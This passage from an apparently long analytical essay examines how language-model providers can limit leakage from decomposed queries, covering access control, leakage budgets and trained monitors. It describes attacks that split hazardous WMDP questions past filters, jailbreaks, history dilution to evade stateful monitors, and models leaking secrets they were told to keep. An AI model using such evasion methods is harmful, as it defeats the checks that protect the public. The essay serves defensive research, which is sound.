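Brewer and Nash tried to reproduce the policy with Bell and LaPadula's labels but could not do so fully. A firm could assign each analyst a permitted combination of companies in advance. But if a colleague fell ill and management wanted the analyst to take over a different oil company, his labels would not be enough to determine whether the change was safe, because they show what he was allowed to open, not what he has opened. Assigning companies in advance also takes away his free choice.

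If the company puts the two payroll totals in the same conflict class, a manager gets whichever he asks for first and is refused the other. But a Chinese Wall can represent only conflicts between pairs. Suppose Ana earns 64,000, Ben 58,000 and Carla 60,000, and the assistant can report the total for any two of them: 122,000 for Ana and Ben, 124,000 for Ana and Carla, and 118,000 for Ben and Carla. Any two of these totals leave every salary undetermined, but all three together reveal Ana's, since (122,000 + 124,000 − 118,000) / 2 = 64,000. A Chinese Wall can prevent this by putting two of the totals in one conflict class and the third in a class of its own. A manager can then have the third total and either of the others, but he can't have the two in the same class, although that pair is just as safe. No choice of classes allows every pair of totals and blocks all three together.

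Such a wall can also require many people. Brewer and Nash prove that a class with five companies needs at least five analysts for every company to be accessible to someone. A department of ten people has one full total and ten totals that each leave out one person. If all eleven totals conflict, eleven different people are needed for every total to be seen by someone.

Brewer and Nash expressly set inference aside. Their table records only what a user has opened on the computer, so it omits an old budget in a drawer. They also let everybody read sanitized information, meaning company data disguised so that readers can't tell whose it is. They note that this requires enough data to stop readers from working out the source, and then assume that it can be done. Departmental totals are sanitized salaries, so in the payroll assistant's case they assume the problem is already solved.

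Brewer and Nash address one kind of cooperation between users. Suppose that one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, while another can read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. The first could copy Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, where the second would find them. To prevent this, they forbid a user to write to one company's files while he can read another's unsanitized data. The rule works because the firm controls the files that both analysts use, whereas a model provider does not control a document into which two users paste their answers.

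### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

The Chinese Wall is enforceable because a breach happens at a definite moment, when the analyst opens the second company's file. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that every policy enforceable in this way has that feature. He considered monitors that watch a system step by step and stop it before it breaks the policy. For the payroll assistant, the steps of a run are queries and answers. A security policy, in his definition, is a condition on the set Π of all runs that the system could produce. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so it can enforce a policy 𝒫 only if 𝒫 comes down to a test p on individual runs:

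𝒫(Π) holds if and only if p(σ) holds for every run σ in Π.

The monitor can observe only the steps a run has taken so far, which imposes two more requirements. A run that has failed the test must count as failed however it continues. And every run that fails must do so after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a reason to act. Computer scientists call policies that satisfy all three conditions safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is that a program sends no messages after reading a file. To enforce this, the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read one. "Every user eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer might still come however long a user has waited.

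"The user learns nothing about Ana's salary" fails the first condition. For example, suppose two assistants can reply only "noted" or "done". The first chooses at random, while the second replies "noted" if Ana earns more than 60,000 and "done" otherwise. The user knows which assistant he is using. If Ana earns 64,000 and the user's query gets the reply "noted", he learns that she earns more than 60,000 from the second assistant but nothing from the first. The salary, query and reply are the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only the run must reach the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one.

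What the reply reveals depends on what the assistant would have replied if Ana's salary had been different, which isn't part of the run. In Schneider's terms, every run of the informative assistant is also a possible run of the random one. A test on individual runs that passes the random assistant must therefore pass the informative one too. Schneider credits McLean (1994) with proving that policies on information flow can't be reduced to such a test.

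This limit comes from a lack of information, not from undecidability. The example has only two replies, so more computing power wouldn't help the monitor. Replacing a bad answer with a refusal, instead of stopping the system, doesn't let the monitor enforce more policies either. Basin et al. (2012) mention later models in which a monitor can also insert and suppress actions, but such a monitor still observes only one run.

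A monitor with access to how the assistant computes its answers can do better, because it can work out what the replies would have been for other salaries. Schneider excludes such mechanisms from his theorem and calls their power an open question. His theorem therefore applies only to stateful monitors that have the query history and nothing else.

Such a monitor can still enforce a stronger policy that implies the one the provider wants. For example, the provider could require that no answer draws on Ana's record, and the monitor could stop a breach at the step where the assistant opens that record. The answers then can't vary with her salary, so they reveal nothing about it unless other people's pay is a clue to hers. However, the finance office loses the total for the department of ten. The rule against overlapping totals allows that total but guarantees less, because the user still learns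 the average, though he can't calculate Ana's pay. Schneider warns that a stronger policy may also forbid harmless runs, and that the most extreme policy forbids everything.

Language models make this substitution harder. The monitor has to observe the forbidden step, and Schneider notes that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep within it, and that whoever writes the policy must identify them all. If the salaries are in a file, the monitor can watch that file. But much of a language model's information is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training, and the model has no separate step in which it retrieves information on a dangerous subject. A provider can withhold whole capabilities from some users more easily than it can label individual facts.

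### Vetted users in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now do this. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) set out baseline safeguards for all users and a pilot programme of trusted access for defensive work. In April, the company was extending the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also introduced a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about cybersecurity.

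The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra go further. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned a broad release but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Wider access for defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers include the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

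Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same day, and according to its *System Card* (2026), they have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations vetted through a life sciences verification programme, and a similar programme for cybersecurity was planned for "the near future". Anthropic's later product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the same arrangement for the next version.

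Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and only safeguards separate them, so a user who got past all of Fable 5.1's restrictions would have the abilities of Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a firmer separation in the earlier Fable 5, which handed certain high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a model without the reasoning ability to complete them. The safeguards still had to recognise which requests to hand over.

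Anthropic also gives all its enterprise customers indirect access to the stronger configuration through Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. This resembles the use Glukhov and colleagues found for templates, since results pass from a higher level to a lower one through a narrow channel. But this channel is much wider than a list of approved sentences, so it is harder to check.

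These arrangements adopt the security view only in part. The developers use access control to decide which configuration a person gets, but within each tier they still rely on trained refusals and classifiers, which are semantic censorship. Neither company offers a proof that its restrictions hold. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to block some benign requests and says they are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Tiers also do little to prevent composition, because a member of the public can still collect whatever parts the general version provides.

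A provider that vets its users judges people instead of texts. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to exploit it, and the wording may not show which. It is often easier to check whether the sender works for a hospital's security team, since employers have contracts and reputations to lose. But the check may miss a false identity, and it provides little evidence of what a genuine employee will do a year later or whom they will show the answers to. Vetting probably also excludes capable people who have no institution to vouch for them.

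Access control works only if the system verifies a person's clearance level independently of what he claims in the conversation. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, a user gains no access by saying that he has clearance. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

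## The view that leakage can be measured and budgeted

Access control restricts who may use a system, but not how much authorised users can infer from its answers. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, by Glukhov and colleagues (first released in July 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025), treats this leakage as something a provider can measure and keep below a chosen limit. Measuring how much answers change users' beliefs avoids the undecidable question of what a text would do or enable, but it requires the provider to make assumptions about what users believed beforehand.

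### How much one user has learned

Take a forbidden question with one correct answer. If p is the user's prior for that answer and p′ is his posterior, the impermissible information leakage is

IIL = p′ ln(p′/p).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A user who starts with a probability of 1/4 for Ana's true salary and ends with 1/2 has gained ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If he ends up certain, he has gained ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

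Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm of the ratio by the final probability the user assigns to the right answer, because the logarithm alone ignores how high that probability is. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so both have a logarithm of 2.20 nats, even though the first leaves the user nearly sure of the right answer and the second leaves the user thinking it very unlikely. Multiplying by the final probability gives 1.98 nats for the first and 0.020 for the second.

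This weighting suits questions where the user must commit to a single answer, but it is less suited to secrets he can test by trial and error. Suppose a locker has a million possible codes and some answers narrow them to a thousand. The probability of the true code rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the IIL is only 0.007 nats, but someone at the locker now has to try at most a thousand codes instead of a million.

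The measure can also be negative, because an answer may lead the user away from the truth. If his probability for Ana's true salary falls from 1/4 to 1/10, the score is −0.09, close to the lowest possible from that starting point. A provider therefore can't offset many true answers with a few misleading ones.

### Averages and worst cases

A provider has to choose its safeguards before it knows which replies a user will get. Glukhov and colleagues therefore define an expected leakage, which averages over the histories h that k queries might produce. If A is the set of forbidden answers, it is

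L = Σₕ P(h) Σ_{a ∈ A} p(a|h) ln[p(a|h)/p(a)].

The proofs weight each history by how likely it is from the user's point of view, given his prior.

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, has the same formula as expected leakage, except that the inner sum covers every answer, including permitted ones. Suppose the company treats only salaries above 60,000 as confidential, and Ana earns 52,000. Mutual information includes the information a user gains by learning her salary, but expected leakage does not. If Ana's four possible salaries are equally likely, an assistant that always gives the true figure has a mutual information of 1.39 nats and an expected leakage of 0.69 nats.

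The guarantee that Glukhov and colleagues want from a provider is a worst case of this average. A mechanism M (whatever stands between the model and the user and may alter the replies) is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if

L ≤ ε for every choice of k queries and every prior in a collection Φ.

The provider chooses Φ to represent the users it wants to guard against. One way to meet a limit on leakage is to withhold replies at random, but this makes the service less useful to ordinary users.

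Because ε limits an average, it permits rare but complete disclosures. For example, an assistant could ignore questions about Ana's pay 138 times out of 139, at random, and otherwise give the exact figure. If a user initially considers four salaries equally likely, each query leaks 1.39/139 nats on average, so the assistant meets a limit of ε = 0.01 for a single query. A user who asks 139 times has a 63% chance of getting the figure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one full disclosure would do. A provider worried mainly about such disclosures would need to limit the leakage in each history instead of the average.

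### Adding up the leaks

Checking every possible set of k queries is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a limit for k queries from the limit for one. If the mechanism leaks at most ε on any single query, their Theorem 5.3 states that

L ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k.

Each D_j measures how strongly the j-th answer still depends on the earlier answers once the answer to the forbidden question is fixed. If the assistant adds an independent random error each time it reports Ana's salary, every D_j is zero and the limit is kε.

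Even in this favourable case, the limit soon stops being useful. On a question with four equally likely options, nobody can learn more than 1.39 nats. With ε = 0.01, the theorem's limit reaches 1.39 nats after 139 queries and rules out nothing from then on. This assumes that all four options count as forbidden, as they would if the company wanted to protect Ana's salary whatever its value. If only one option counted, the expected leakage could never exceed a quarter of 1.39, or 0.35 nats, and the limit would be useless from 35 queries on.

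The theorem does not show that the user will know the answer by then, because repeated answers may overlap, and he would then learn less than the sum. But to guarantee a total of at most 0.1 nats over 1,000 queries, a provider would have to limit each query to 0.0001 nats, unless it had another argument for the guarantee.

The payroll totals are a harder case. Suppose a user thinks the other nine people's combined pay could be any of 100 equally likely figures, spaced 6,000 apart. The total for all ten people then leaks only 0.018 nats about Ana's salary, and the total without her leaks nothing. Together they leak all 1.39 nats. Almost all the leak comes from the dependence between the two answers, since both contain the same unknown sum. Once Ana's salary is fixed, either total determines the other, and D₂ is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The theorem's limit is therefore 4.64 nats, more than three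 times what there is to learn about her salary.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that the dependence terms vanish if the model encodes a single true value and every output is a deterministic function of it. That condition fails here because the totals depend on nine other salaries besides Ana's. It probably fails for many decomposed questions too, since their parts are often useful only in combination. So kε is a reasonable limit for a user who keeps asking about the same thing, but it may be badly wrong for one who gathers answers to different parts of a question.

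A provider could remove the dependence by protecting the whole salary table instead of Ana's entry. Every total is a function of the table, so the answers are independent once the table is fixed. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) has a comparable result for a stricter, worst-case measure. If the mechanism that makes a second release does not use the first, the second release's own leakage is enough for the bound. But when the whole table counts as secret, the department's total alone leaks about 4.6 nats, and most of that is information the finance office needs.

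### What the proof covers

The proof in the appendix adds one query at a time. The leakage from m + 1 answers equals the leakage from the first m plus whatever the next answer adds for a user who has already seen them. For mutual information, that addition satisfies an exact identity:

addition = leakage of the new answer alone + D − overlap,

where the overlap is the mutual information between the new answer and the history. The overlap is never negative, so dropping it gives an upper limit, and repeating the step k times gives the theorem. In the payroll example the overlap is 3.24 nats, which is why the limit is so loose.

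The argument is sound for mutual information, but the theorem concerns only forbidden answers. The proof's last step sums over all answers, and if some of them are permitted, the forbidden answers' share of the overlap can be negative. Suppose a user thinks a forbidden and a permitted answer are equally likely. If the forbidden answer is true, each reply is "noted" or "done" with equal probability. If the permitted answer is true, every reply is "noted". One reply leaks 0.0719 nats and two leak 0.1454, slightly more than twice as much, even though the replies are independent given the true answer.

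The excess is about one per cent and is easy to fix. Expected leakage never exceeds mutual information, so a provider can use the theorem safely if it limits the mutual information of each query. In the four-option example, where every answer is forbidden, the two measures are equal and no fix is needed.

The theorem's scope is a larger restriction. It covers only mechanisms without memory, which treat each query as if it were the first, and it assumes the k queries are fixed in advance. Real users choose their next question after reading the last answer. The questioning model in Glukhov and colleagues' own experiment did the same, writing the second of its two rounds of questions after it had the replies to the first. A limit for such users would have to hold for every belief they could reach along the way, not only the beliefs they started with.

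### What a mechanism with memory could add

Glukhov and colleagues leave memory out because a user can put each query in a new conversation, where the model can't read the previous conversations. But a stateful monitor that reads across the account can still use the earlier queries.

A monitor with the query history can measure how much leakage the next answer would add, instead of assuming the worst. If a manager who has the department's total asks for the total without Ana, the second answer would add 1.37 nats, and a monitor with a budget of 0.5 nats would refuse it. A mechanism without memory would answer both queries, because each leaks almost nothing on its own.

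Memory also helps against a user who repeats a question to average away random errors in the replies. An assistant that remembers its first reply can repeat it word for word, so the later queries reveal nothing new.

A monitor can also divide the budget unevenly among queries. Without memory, a provider that allows 0.5 nats of leakage over 100 queries has to limit each query to 0.005, including the one for which a legitimate user most needs an accurate answer. With memory, it can allow 0.4 for that query and count only what the others actually leak, which is nothing for most questions about the holiday calendar.

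These gains depend on the monitor having the right history and a fairly accurate model of the user's beliefs. A person with twenty accounts that the provider cannot link has twenty leakage budgets. At 0.1 nats each, they add up to 2.0 nats, which is more than the whole secret in the salary example, and dependence between answers on different accounts could increase the leakage further. The history also omits the old departmental budget in the manager's drawer, so the monitor would count only 0.018 nats against him for a total that reveals the whole secret to him.

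### Counting the possible answers

There is a cruder limit that requires no assumptions about beliefs. It generalises the count for an assistant with two outputs: with m permitted outputs, k answers can form at most mᵏ different sequences. They therefore carry at most

k log₂ m bits.

This holds for every prior, with or without memory, and for users who choose each question based on earlier answers. Such a user's questions follow from the answers already received, so they create no additional sequences. The count has to include everything the user can observe, even a deliberate delay.

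An assistant with 1,000 approved outputs can convey about 10 bits per answer, or 50 bits over five answers. A general assistant that writes 500-token replies from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey about 8,300 bits per reply, while identifying one of four salaries takes only two. Even a one-bit answer can convey 0.69 nats, 69 times the ε of 0.01 used above. Counting outputs can therefore limit the loss of large secrets, such as a whole customer file, but it offers little protection for small ones.

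The same calculation shows exactly in what sense leakage is unbounded, even though each query can leak only a limited amount. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, each with four equally likely salaries. The full salary table contains 20,000 bits, and a larger company's table would contain more. If a provider limits neither the number of queries nor the set of outputs, k log₂ m grows without limit, and no fixed number of bits covers every secret a user might seek. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses the leakage per query to bound how many queries a user needs to learn a secret. If the secret is one of K equally likely strings, and replies that are independent once the secret is fixed leak I bits each, a user who accepts a probability δ of being wrong needs at least ((1 − δ) log₂ K − 1)/I queries.

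Experiments are needed to find out how much of this capacity a model uses, and it may use some of it even when instructed not to. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested language models by giving them a secret word, telling them not to reveal it and asking for a short story. The word appeared in none of the stories, so a filter that searched for it would have passed them all, but the themes and wording often gave it away. In two model families, models with 12 billion parameters or more leaked the word at rates of 83 to 84%, while those with 3 or 8 billion did not leak it. Short jokes leaked almost nothing, as one might expect from an output with less room for choice.

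### What the user already knows

The guarantee holds for priors in the collection Φ, so its protection depends on which users a provider includes. A result from database research shows that no useful system can extend the guarantee to everyone.

Dalenius proposed in 1977 that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard in general. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little about her height from this alone, but can work it out exactly after looking up the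 average.

The payroll assistant is vulnerable in the same way. A user who has heard that Ana earns 2,800 more than the departmental average needs only that average, 61,200, to work out that she earns 64,000.

The general proof constructs such a hint for any database that answers questions whose answers the user could not have guessed. It extracts from those answers a string of bits r that looks random to anyone without access to the database. If y is the sensitive fact, also written as a string of bits, the hint is y ⊕ r, where ⊕ means adding the two strings bit by bit without carrying. The hint also looks random, so it is useless on its own, but someone who can query the database can recover r and then y. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent this as long as they remain useful, because some methods extract the same r from slightly different versions of the data.

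In *Differential Privacy*, which contains an earlier version of the theorem, Dwork compares this with encryption. A cipher can hide everything from an eavesdropper because only the intended reader has the key. A database has no such key, since its intended user is also the adversary. She also observes that the height example works whether or not Terry Gross is in the database, so deleting Gross's record would not protect her. Dwork's response was differential privacy, which limits only what a person's own record adds to the answers.

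The theorem implies that a provider with a leakage budget has to leave some possible users out of Φ. If Φ includes the user with the hint about Ana, an accurate average leaks 1.39 nats, so the provider can't publish it under any smaller budget. If Φ excludes him, the provider can publish the average, but its guarantee doesn't apply to him.

The collection also has to describe more than probabilities for the forbidden answers. Two users may both assign probability 1/4 to each of Ana's possible salaries, though only one of them has heard the hint. That user can work out her salary from an average that reveals almost nothing to the other. So the provider has to make assumptions about everything a user knows that could connect the model's answers to the secret. Someone could perhaps list such facts for a payroll system, but it is hard to see how anyone would do this for biology.

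Dwork and Naor's theorem establishes that a damaging hint exists but does not show that anybody has it, and they call the adversary in the proof "arguably contrived". They conclude that any discussion of limiting disclosure must address outside information, but they reject the idea that researchers should give up on the subject. A provider can accept all this and still state a useful guarantee if it also states what it assumes users know.

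### An experiment on hazardous knowledge

Glukhov and colleagues tested whether decomposition gets information past filters that check one exchange at a time. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept only the questions that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, which left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity.

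A small language model played the user and put at most six questions to a larger one, and the experimenters calculated its IIL for the correct option. They used three small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The four larger models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, DeRTa (which had additional training in refusal) and a version of Llama that had undergone unlearning, an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge. Three classifiers (Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma) checked each question, and the last two also checked the question together with its reply. If any classifier raised a flag, the small model received nothing. For comparison, the experimenters ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, under the same conditions.

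Decomposition produced a larger average gain than PAIR and raised fewer flags. It also remained effective against DeRTa and the unlearned model. Unlearning had cut Llama's own score on WMDP from 66.0% to 37.5%, and in biology from 81.9% to 44.2%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 82.4% to 76.0%. Decomposition may have still worked on the unlearned model because the ordinary background facts it relies on mostly survived.

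The ICLR version shows the average gains only in charts, but it reports the figures for one biology question. The small model initially assigned a probability of 10% to the correct option and 84% to a wrong one. After decomposition, it assigned 98.5% to the correct option, an IIL of 2.25 nats. After the jailbreak, it assigned 80% to the correct option, an IIL of 1.66 nats.

In the October 2024 preprint, Glukhov and colleagues tabulated averages from a smaller experiment. The experiment used 35 questions in biology, 64 in chemistry and none in cybersecurity, and tested two small models and only one larger one, Llama 3.1 70B. These averages therefore should not replace the later results.

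| Small model | Method | Biology (mean IIL) | Chemistry (mean IIL) | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

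A user who initially gave each option a probability of 1/4 would have to raise the correct one to about 0.81 to score 0.95 nats, and to about 0.58 to score 0.48. Decomposition scored higher in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but Mistral in chemistry (p = 0.317).

Decomposition also failed often. Some of the small model's questions left out context that the larger model needed, particularly in cybersecurity. Others repeated the original question, sometimes because the answer was a single fact that could not be pieced together from other facts. Glukhov and colleagues expect models that reason better to decompose questions better. All the models and filters here date from 2024, so the size of these gains does not indicate how much current ones would leak.

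The design limits what one can conclude about monitors. The filters were stateless, so the experiment is good evidence against checking exchanges one at a time but doesn't test a monitor that reads all six together. The gain was also measured against the small model's belief before it asked anything, so some of it may have come from working through the problem in steps, which the small model could have done by answering its own questions.

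The experiment also falls short of what a budget requires, because it measured only how much particular small models learned with a particular method. A more skilful user might have learned more from the same replies. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. In its game, an adversary tries to infer one hidden bit from k harmless outputs, after studying the public version of the model to learn how its wording varies with such secrets. That study takes place elsewhere, so the deployment that holds the secret receives only the k queries. The adversary works from text alone, so the measured leakage is a lower bound on what someone with access to the model's internal values could extract.

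A budget needs an upper bound on leakage that no user in Φ can exceed. Theorem 5.3 provides one only after someone has established ε for every query and every prior in the collection. A statistician can calculate ε for a payroll system that releases sums with known random errors, but Glukhov and colleagues' experiment does not estimate it for any language model.

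## The view that trained monitors are good enough

Researchers who hold the fourth view treat the problem as classification and do not rely on an upper bound on leakage. They collect examples of users who split up a forbidden task, build a monitor to recognise them, and measure how often it succeeds.

The main argument for this approach is that worst-case theorems don't measure how much misuse a provider is missing. Rice's theorem holds whether a program that defeats the monitor turns up daily or never, and so does Dwork and Naor's theorem about revealing hints. To learn how many salary snoopers got past its monitor last month, a provider has to test the monitor against people, or models, that behave like them.

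A monitor that often fails can also be worth having, because the risk of being caught deters some people. Suppose that knowing Ana's salary is worth 100 to a curious colleague, and that he would be dismissed and lose 20,000 if the company caught him working it out. He has reason not to try once his risk of detection exceeds 100/20,000, or one in two hundred. The same monitor would do little to deter a stranger with a throwaway account, who has only the account to lose.

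A monitor has more chances to stop a long project than a short one. If a user needs twenty useful answers and the monitor has only a 10% chance of blocking each one, the user gets all twenty about 12% of the time, assuming the blocks are independent and one block ends the project. A stateless filter can't meet the second condition, because the user can ask again. A monitor with a query history can count the user's attempts and suspend them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses similar reasoning for biology. OpenAI worries less about a single response that gets past one safeguard, because it assumes a threat actor would need tailored help over many steps. It therefore aims for "meaningful friction" through refusals, blocks and bans. The argument is weaker when two answers are enough to reveal a secret.

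### Monitors that follow one user

Chen Yueh-Han, Nitish Joshi and colleagues (2025) took the most direct approach in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Their monitor judges all the user's requests so far in a session together. Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, covers 4,641 tasks but contains no unrelated everyday requests, so results on it are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on ordinary traffic.

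Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, ran a monitor of this kind on their own mixed traffic as a baseline. It caught a fairly competitive share of the harmful tasks but flagged more than 10% of harmless requests, a rate they consider unusable in practice. The test probably put the monitor at a disadvantage, because it was designed to follow one person's session and the traffic mixed requests from different people. It might do better for a provider with reliable accounts.

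Brown and colleagues argue that most misuse benchmarks are either so easy that an attacker wouldn't need a strong model, or so mild that strong models answer the questions anyway. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the benchmark that Glukhov and colleagues used, and splitting up WMDP questions gave worse results than asking them directly. This makes Glukhov and colleagues' experiment weaker evidence about real misuse, though they had kept only the questions that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

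Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses produces better questions by rewriting and filtering WMDP questions. GPT-4.1 first made the questions harder and more hazardous. Brown and colleagues then kept a question only if several strong, compliant models agreed on its answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the agreement test, and 1,227 of those were also refused. Fifty biology questions passed every filter, along with some in cybersecurity.

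Their measure of harm is misuse uplift,

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of the tasks T that an attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that his own weak model completes alone. Splitting helped most against the models that refused most. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly and to 18.7% under the best jailbreak, but an attacker who split the questions got 50.6% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 64.7% directly, and there the best jailbreak (88.7%) beat splitting (82.0%).

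In the detection test, pieces of the new questions counted as harmful and pieces of ordinary WMDP questions counted as harmless. Each detector's result was its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, a filter that read one piece at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After further training on a fifth of the test attacks, which favors the defender, its AUC rose to 0.76 and 0.89.

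Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor stores up to 30 of each user's queries, choosing those that the trained filter scored as most suspicious. A language model then reads them together and labels the user. They tested the monitor on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 queries. With the trained Llama Guard as the language model, memory raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but with the larger Llama-3-70B it raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. So a model that reasons better makes better use of the same history. Even at an AUC of 0.86, the monitor ranks a benign user as more suspicious than a malicious one in about one of every seven such pairs.

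The adversary in this study adapted by diluting his history with harmless queries. This defeats a monitor that stores only the latest queries, since the older ones drop out. Keeping the most suspicious queries helps, but Brown and colleagues found that dilution could still significantly increase false positives for every classifier they tried. They give curves instead of a single false-positive rate.

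Their selection rule can also miss inference, because it keeps queries that look suspicious individually, and a well-chosen piece of a decomposed task doesn't. In a history of 400 payroll questions, either of the two questions about totals that together reveal Ana's salary would be unlikely to rank in the top 30. The monitor should therefore work best against users who split a task carelessly.

### A monitor that follows everybody

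Sun and colleagues built TwinGate for a provider that can't use accounts to link requests. Requests arrive anonymously in one stream, and any number of other people's requests may separate the pieces of a harmful task. TwinGate therefore stores everyone's requests, each as two vectors, which are lists of numbers that small language models compute from the text. The first vector represents the text's ordinary meaning. The second comes from a model trained to place the pieces of one harmful task close together, even if they seem to have little in common.

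For a harmful piece i in a batch of training texts, let zᵢ be its vector, scaled to length 1, and let P(i) be the other pieces of the same task. Training minimises

ℓᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} ln [exp(zᵢ·z_p/T) / Σ_{j ≠ i} exp(zᵢ·z_j/T)].

The product zᵢ·z_p grows as the two vectors get closer, T is a constant, and j runs over everything else in the batch. The loss falls as pieces of the same task move closer together and away from everything else. Harmless requests appear only in the sum in the denominator, so training pushes harmful pieces away from them without forcing harmless requests into clusters. When Sun and colleagues clustered harmless requests as well, detection collapsed.

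When a request arrives, TwinGate first looks for an earlier one with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats that request's verdict. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if its second vector is within a set distance of any earlier request's second vector. The first piece of a new task normally passes because nothing in the history matches it.

Even a version trained on salary questions could miss a leak or block a harmless request to the payroll assistant. The requests for the totals with and without Ana differ by two words, so the first check might treat the second request as a repetition and let it through. The monitor links requests by meaning, regardless of who sent them, so if the second check blocks that request instead, it blocks it for everyone, including the manager who is planning Ana's transfer and has never seen the full total.

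Sun and colleagues tested the system on a dataset of 3.62 million requests, which includes 603,842 unrelated harmless requests and the pieces of about 250,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. The same three models split both kinds of task so that differences in style would not reveal which tasks were harmful. A harmful task stayed in the dataset only if its pieces passed individually and the combined answers were harmful and usable. Sun and colleagues reserved a tenth of the tasks for testing and counted a harmful task as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its pieces.

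On that measure, TwinGate caught more than 76% of the tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. At the same recall (the share of harmful tasks caught), the sequential monitor blocked nearly a hundred times as many harmless requests. Llama Guard and a filter trained to recognise intent, which both read one request at a time, caught far fewer tasks while blocking a similar share of harmless requests. When Sun and colleagues required two similar earlier requests before a block instead of one, recall fell from 77% to 73%. Requiring three lowered it to 51%.

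The low false-positive rate is partly due to the choice of harmless requests. Sun and colleagues took them from general collections of instructions and discarded any that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, which probably removed many questions from toxicologists and security engineers. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, designed their harmless users to ask about hazardous subjects. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, so their scores are not a reliable way to rank the monitors.

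Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against attackers who adapted to it. An automated attacker that succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended model succeeded 9% of the time against TwinGate. The rate rose to 16% when a second model reworded every piece, and to 18% when the attacker had the monitor's weights and optimised requests against them. Further attempts brought no meaningful gain. In a simulation of an attacker who tries to fill the memory with requests that will get ordinary users blocked, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.2%. These are good results by the standard of Kerckhoffs's principle.

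These results are limited, though, because the automated attacker uses the same framework that split the harmful tasks for TwinGate's training data. Sun and colleagues withheld one of the three splitting models from training and saw only a slight loss in performance, but one of the remaining two comes from the same family as the withheld model. They also explain that the attacker's failed attempts enter the memory and make later requests easier to recognise. An attacker who fails less often would presumably leave TwinGate less to match against.

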